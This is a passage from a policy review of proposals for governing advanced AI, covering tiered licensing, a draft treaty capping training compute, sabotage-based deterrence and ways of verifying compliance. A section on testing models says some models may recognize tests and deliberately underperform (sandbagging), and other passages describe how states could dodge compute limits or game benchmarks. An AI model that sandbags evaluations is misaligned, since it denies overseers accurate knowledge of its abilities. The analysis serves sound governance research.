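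- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. It also qualifies if people can easily make it able to do so.
- **Generality:** it has a wide scope, does tasks for which nobody specifically trained it and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

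The number of strong properties determines a system's tier. If a system has two, its developer must register it before training and get independent safety audits before release. If it has all three, a national authority must approve a safety plan before training. Before release, the developer must guarantee that the risk stays within a fixed limit and build in a shutdown switch that nobody can remove. The developer is also strictly liable, so it must pay for any harm the system does even if nobody was careless. Aguirre hopes these rules would keep companies from building AGI until they could control it.

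Only the top tier is an outright ban. It covers any model that takes more than 10²⁷ operations to train or runs at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The ban would last until states agreed to lift it.

Neither the radar-hunting munition nor the ship defence would fit any of these tiers, because Aguirre uses "AI" for systems that learn from data, not for programs that follow a list of instructions. The target-proposing model and the swarm-directing model would probably share a tier, because although a person approves each target the first one proposes, its owner could easily give it tools and let it act alone. Grouping them this way makes sense if the worry is what a model could do if someone else controlled it, but it would be a poor rule for weapons, where a person's approval of each target matters a great deal.

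Frontier models may already have all three properties. In early 2025, Aguirre counted GPT-4 as strongly general and OpenAI's o3 as strongly intelligent. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did engineering work with considerable autonomy. Chen and colleagues disagree with their critics about whether such a model matches experts across a "broad range" of tasks, and under these restrictions a developer's licence and liability would depend on the answer.

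### A treaty to halt development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it.

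The draft defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that, so the working triggers are amounts of computation:

| Training run | Operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ | Prohibited |
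| Any run between 10²² and those limits | | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Any smaller run | Below 10²² | No oversight |

Anyone who breaks these limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever the purpose of the model. Developers of the monitored runs must submit their code and data for review and use only approved training methods. The draft also restricts research on better methods. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

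Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limited training computation to below the level at which they expected danger. The limit for new models is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. It is also a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, although both are meant to prevent superintelligence, which suggests how little anyone knows about where the danger begins.

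The draft treaty would do little about autonomous weapons. It exempts specialized systems such as self-driving cars, and an autonomous munition needs no large training run. An army could also direct a swarm with a frontier model it had before the treaty, because the draft limits training much more than use.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on threats instead of a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who also led the work on the AGI Score, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. Under their scheme, named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, states would sabotage a rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" before it succeeded. They might start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks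 and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The prospect of sabotage is meant to deter states from making such a bid.

The Cold War doctrine threatened retaliation for a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake once it has happened. Under MAIM, a state has to act before a foreign project succeeds, based on its own judgement of the project's purpose and progress. None of the terms that define the trigger has a measurable threshold. A company building an enormous data centre might be seeking world dominance, planning to sell AI products, or both.

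| | Tiered licensing | Draft treaty | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three strong properties, or a compute cap | Mainly the size of a training run | An "aggressive bid" for dominance |
| Who decides | Regulators and courts | A technical body, with American and Chinese vetoes | The rival state |
| Likely result of a mistake | Extra costs and an appeal | A delayed project and a diplomatic dispute | An attack on a country that may have nuclear weapons |

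The draft treaty also allows members to disrupt a project by force, but only after trying weaker measures, and it commits them to a process for settling disputes. MAIM has no such process, so nobody is there to correct a state that misjudges its rival.

Most alarms could be false if genuine bids for dominance were rare. Suppose a country's spies watch 1,000 large AI projects abroad, of which ten are genuine bids. They recognize nine of the ten and wrongly flag 10% of the other 990. That makes 108 alarms, of which 99 are false. If the spies required stronger evidence, they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more genuine bids.

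AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of each error. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design because it needed no unusual hardware. Few American spies seem to have expected DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Each government also knows that the other may strike on weak evidence, which gives both a reason to strike first.

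A country might attack a rival's AI project because it believes the project is dangerous, even if it isn't. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI will necessarily let one country overpower the rest, but they think the fear of it could be enough to start a war. They cite research in which Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the Go program made by Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power, even though a private company had built it. Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure its rivals, for example by publicly promising never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They concede that a rival might doubt whether the promise would outlast the change in power.

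Other critics also object to the trigger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds the scheme's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage would stop a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI companies has to be good enough to keep out terrorists but bad enough to let foreign governments watch and interfere. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if security improved until cyberattacks failed, only the threat of missiles would be left.

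The best reply to objections to MAIM is that states will behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, and that measures such as better communication and building data centres far from cities could make the resulting threats more stable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, finds it unclear whether MAIM is meant as a prediction or a recommendation. Researchers also disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. But if the prediction is even partly right, the case for a clear trigger is stronger, because vague triggers will lead to real attacks.

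*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests a clearer trigger, for example training a model that reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. But a precise line may not match the danger. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that worries people. Even so, when the penalty for crossing it is an airstrike, a slightly misplaced line is much safer than letting each side draw its own.

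### Regulating uses and effects

In *The Path of Most Resistance*, a Perry World House paper, Dumbacher (2025) doubts that states will restrict AGI itself. She classes AGI as a non-kinetic technology, like the internet or radio. It changes how information flows and has a military effect only when somebody connects it to hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a water plant. Arms control has usually relied on things that other states can see or count, such as missile tests and warheads. States have made binding treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but they have agreed only on voluntary norms for cyberattacks and have no agreement on automation. She expects AGI to follow the pattern of cyberattacks and automation.

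Her history is a good reason to doubt that a treaty on AGI is likely soon, but the distinction between kinetic and non-kinetic technologies does not explain every case. States manage radio frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, whose regulations are binding. She lists autonomy in weapons among the kinetic technologies, yet the only agreement she cites for it is a political declaration. How much a state would give up, and whether others could check its compliance, may matter more than whether a technology is kinetic.

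*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes basing controls on effects. It defines AI weaponization as deliberately using an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to help substantially with either. A system also counts if it has the "objective immediate capability" for any of these. The definition covers a tiny program that guides a drone but not a huge model with no connection to conflict.

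This definition of "weaponized" is broader than it first appears because it requires capability but not intent. A general-purpose model that can find unknown flaws in software would count as weaponized even if its owner used it only to repair them. A very good logistics program could also qualify by creating an asymmetric advantage. Regulators would still have to decide how much capability or advantage is too much.

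Governments find it easier to agree on how AI is used than to agree on restricting general intelligence itself. According to the US government, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that people must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. One government cannot easily see whether an officer in the other's command centre considered an AI's recommendation or just clicked "approve".

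Supporters of a ban on superintelligence raise a different objection, that rules on use work only if somebody is in control. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because they fear it would pursue its own goals regardless of any rule about how people may use it. This argument is strong if such systems are close, but it does not apply to the munition or the ship defence.

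### Checking compliance

A state that gives up AGI will want to know that its rivals have too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that people cannot count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Two states could each conclude from the same evidence that they were ahead.

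Inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence of how general a model is, because no instrument measures it directly. Nuclear inspectors have had an easier task. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | How a state could game it |
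|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The approximate size of a training run | Better algorithms, and computing at the time of use | Hide a run, or divide it into parts that look unrelated |
| Benchmark scores | What a model did on certain tasks with a certain harness | Abilities that nobody tested or that the model did not show | Submit a weaker version of the model |
| Expert panel | A judgement based on many kinds of evidence | Whatever the host country withholds | Appoint loyal experts or classify the evidence |
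| Inspection of data centres | How many chips there are and roughly what they are doing | Small or secret sites, and the abilities of the models | Spread the chips out or misdescribe the work |

### A model just under the limit

Training a model with 15 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. This is 10% below the draft treaty's limit, so the training run would be legal if the inspectors approved it.

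Training methods improve, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a laboratory could run equally large training runs in later years and get much better models:

| Years after the limit takes effect | Operations used | Operations needed for the same ability at the start |
|---|---|---|
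| 0 | 9 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ |
| 1 | 9 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²³ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

After two years, a model trained within the limit would be as capable as one that had once needed eight times the limit. To keep the limit equally strict, states would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations and cut the number of chips that people may own without monitoring from 16 to fewer than two. If they kept lowering it, they would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research, though new ideas are much harder to detect than data centres.

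A laboratory can also use more computation when it runs the model. Suppose the model finds a working attack on a certain computer network in one attempt out of 100, and a simple program can check whether an attack worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so at 10,000 tokens per attempt, all 300 attempts take 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, a ten-millionth of the training run.

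None of this appears in the training total. Aguirre's separate limit on running speed wouldn't prevent these attempts either, since a system at that limit could make all 300 in under a thousandth of a second. Repeated attempts help much less when good answers are hard to recognize, as in open-ended research. But success is easy to recognize in a cyberattack, which is one of the dangers the limits are supposed to reduce.

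### The case against input proxies

Gupta and Reddie object to the premise of such limits, that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on the computing power behind it. They call this belief the "LLM Mirage." They report that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun helps developers train a program to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Both the Ukrainian models and a program trained on Zhousidun would fall far below a compute limit.

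They also argue that a threshold is easy to bargain away when nobody has defined the harm it should prevent. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued rules that restricted exports of advanced chips and models according to computing power. Within four months, the new administration said it would rescind them, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. By that December, the debate had moved from weapons to trade, and the administration allowed approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips for a share of the revenue.

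The military examples are convincing evidence that compute is a poor measure of danger, but weaker evidence that it is a poor measure of generality. A program that finds radars on ships is narrow, so a limit on AGI should not cover it. DeepSeek-R1 is a better test because it is a general-purpose model, and its developers trained it on chips that complied with export controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is four times their limit but only a twenty-fifth of the 10²⁶ at which a 2023 US order required developers to report. A low enough limit would have covered R1, but it would also have covered many models that nobody is worried about.

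Aguirre accepts much of this criticism. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and expects that states may eventually need rules based on capabilities. He argues for starting with compute because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and those chips could report how much computation they perform.

### Testing the model

Benchmarks come closer to measuring generality, but rival states would find them hard to use. An inspector needs access to the model, which may be its owner's most valuable secret. Both sides would have to agree on the tasks and the harness, and a state that saw the tasks in advance could train for them. A state trying to avoid a limit would aim for a low score instead, by submitting a weaker version of its model or the same model with a poor harness.

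Test results may also be misleading because some models can recognize a test and behave differently than they would in use. A model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Dumbacher warns that militaries will have to allow for this when they test advanced models. Testers can make tests more realistic, compare results across many conditions and look for signs of deliberate failure in the model's reasoning, but these methods cannot rule out sandbagging.

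A high score on a secret test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Such tests can therefore help a company prove that it has built AGI, but they are less useful for a treaty whose members have to show that they have not built it.

Gupta and Reddie propose benchmarks for particular weapon tasks instead of for general intelligence. Examiners would update the tests continually, try to defeat the systems, and take account of data and algorithms as well as computing power. For example, they might measure how reliably a program finds a destroyer's radar in photographs taken through fog, using only a chip small enough for a drone. A narrow program could score well on this test even if it failed every test of AGI.

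Such a test is clearly connected to harm, and a regulator could use it to decide which software or data to control. It would still miss tasks that nobody had thought of, which is a serious gap for a general-purpose model. Publishing the test could help developers build the weapon, while keeping it secret would make the results harder for other states to trust. The test would be more useful for export controls, which one government can run alone, than for an agreement between rivals.

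### Experts and inspectors

A panel of experts could consider evidence that does not fit into a score, such as a laboratory's plans, its staff's research and a model's behaviour over several weeks. OpenAI and Microsoft chose a panel for their contract before they dropped the AGI trigger. The draft treaty's technical body is a stronger version of such a panel, because it could pause a training run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities. Its director could also tighten the limits at once for 30 days, after which China and the United States would both have to agree.

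That double veto makes the treaty more acceptable to the two powers but weakens it when they disagree. If American experts thought a Chinese model was dangerously capable and Chinese experts did not, each side could cite a respectable definition to support its view. Secrecy would make the disagreement harder to settle. Outsiders have already had this problem on a small scale with METR's redacted review of Anthropic.

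Data centres are easier to inspect, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. The draft would also let them install cameras and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Chips that report their own activity could eventually replace some visits, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions are probably two to five years away.

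The largest sites are hard to hide because of their size and power consumption. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. By their estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit for a new model, so one small hidden site is not much of a threat at first, but the threat would grow as training methods improved.

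Sixteen chips are also more than enough to run an existing model. Inspectors who found such a site could establish that nobody had trained a large new model there, but they could not tell from the chips whether the model running on them was translating letters or choosing targets for a swarm.
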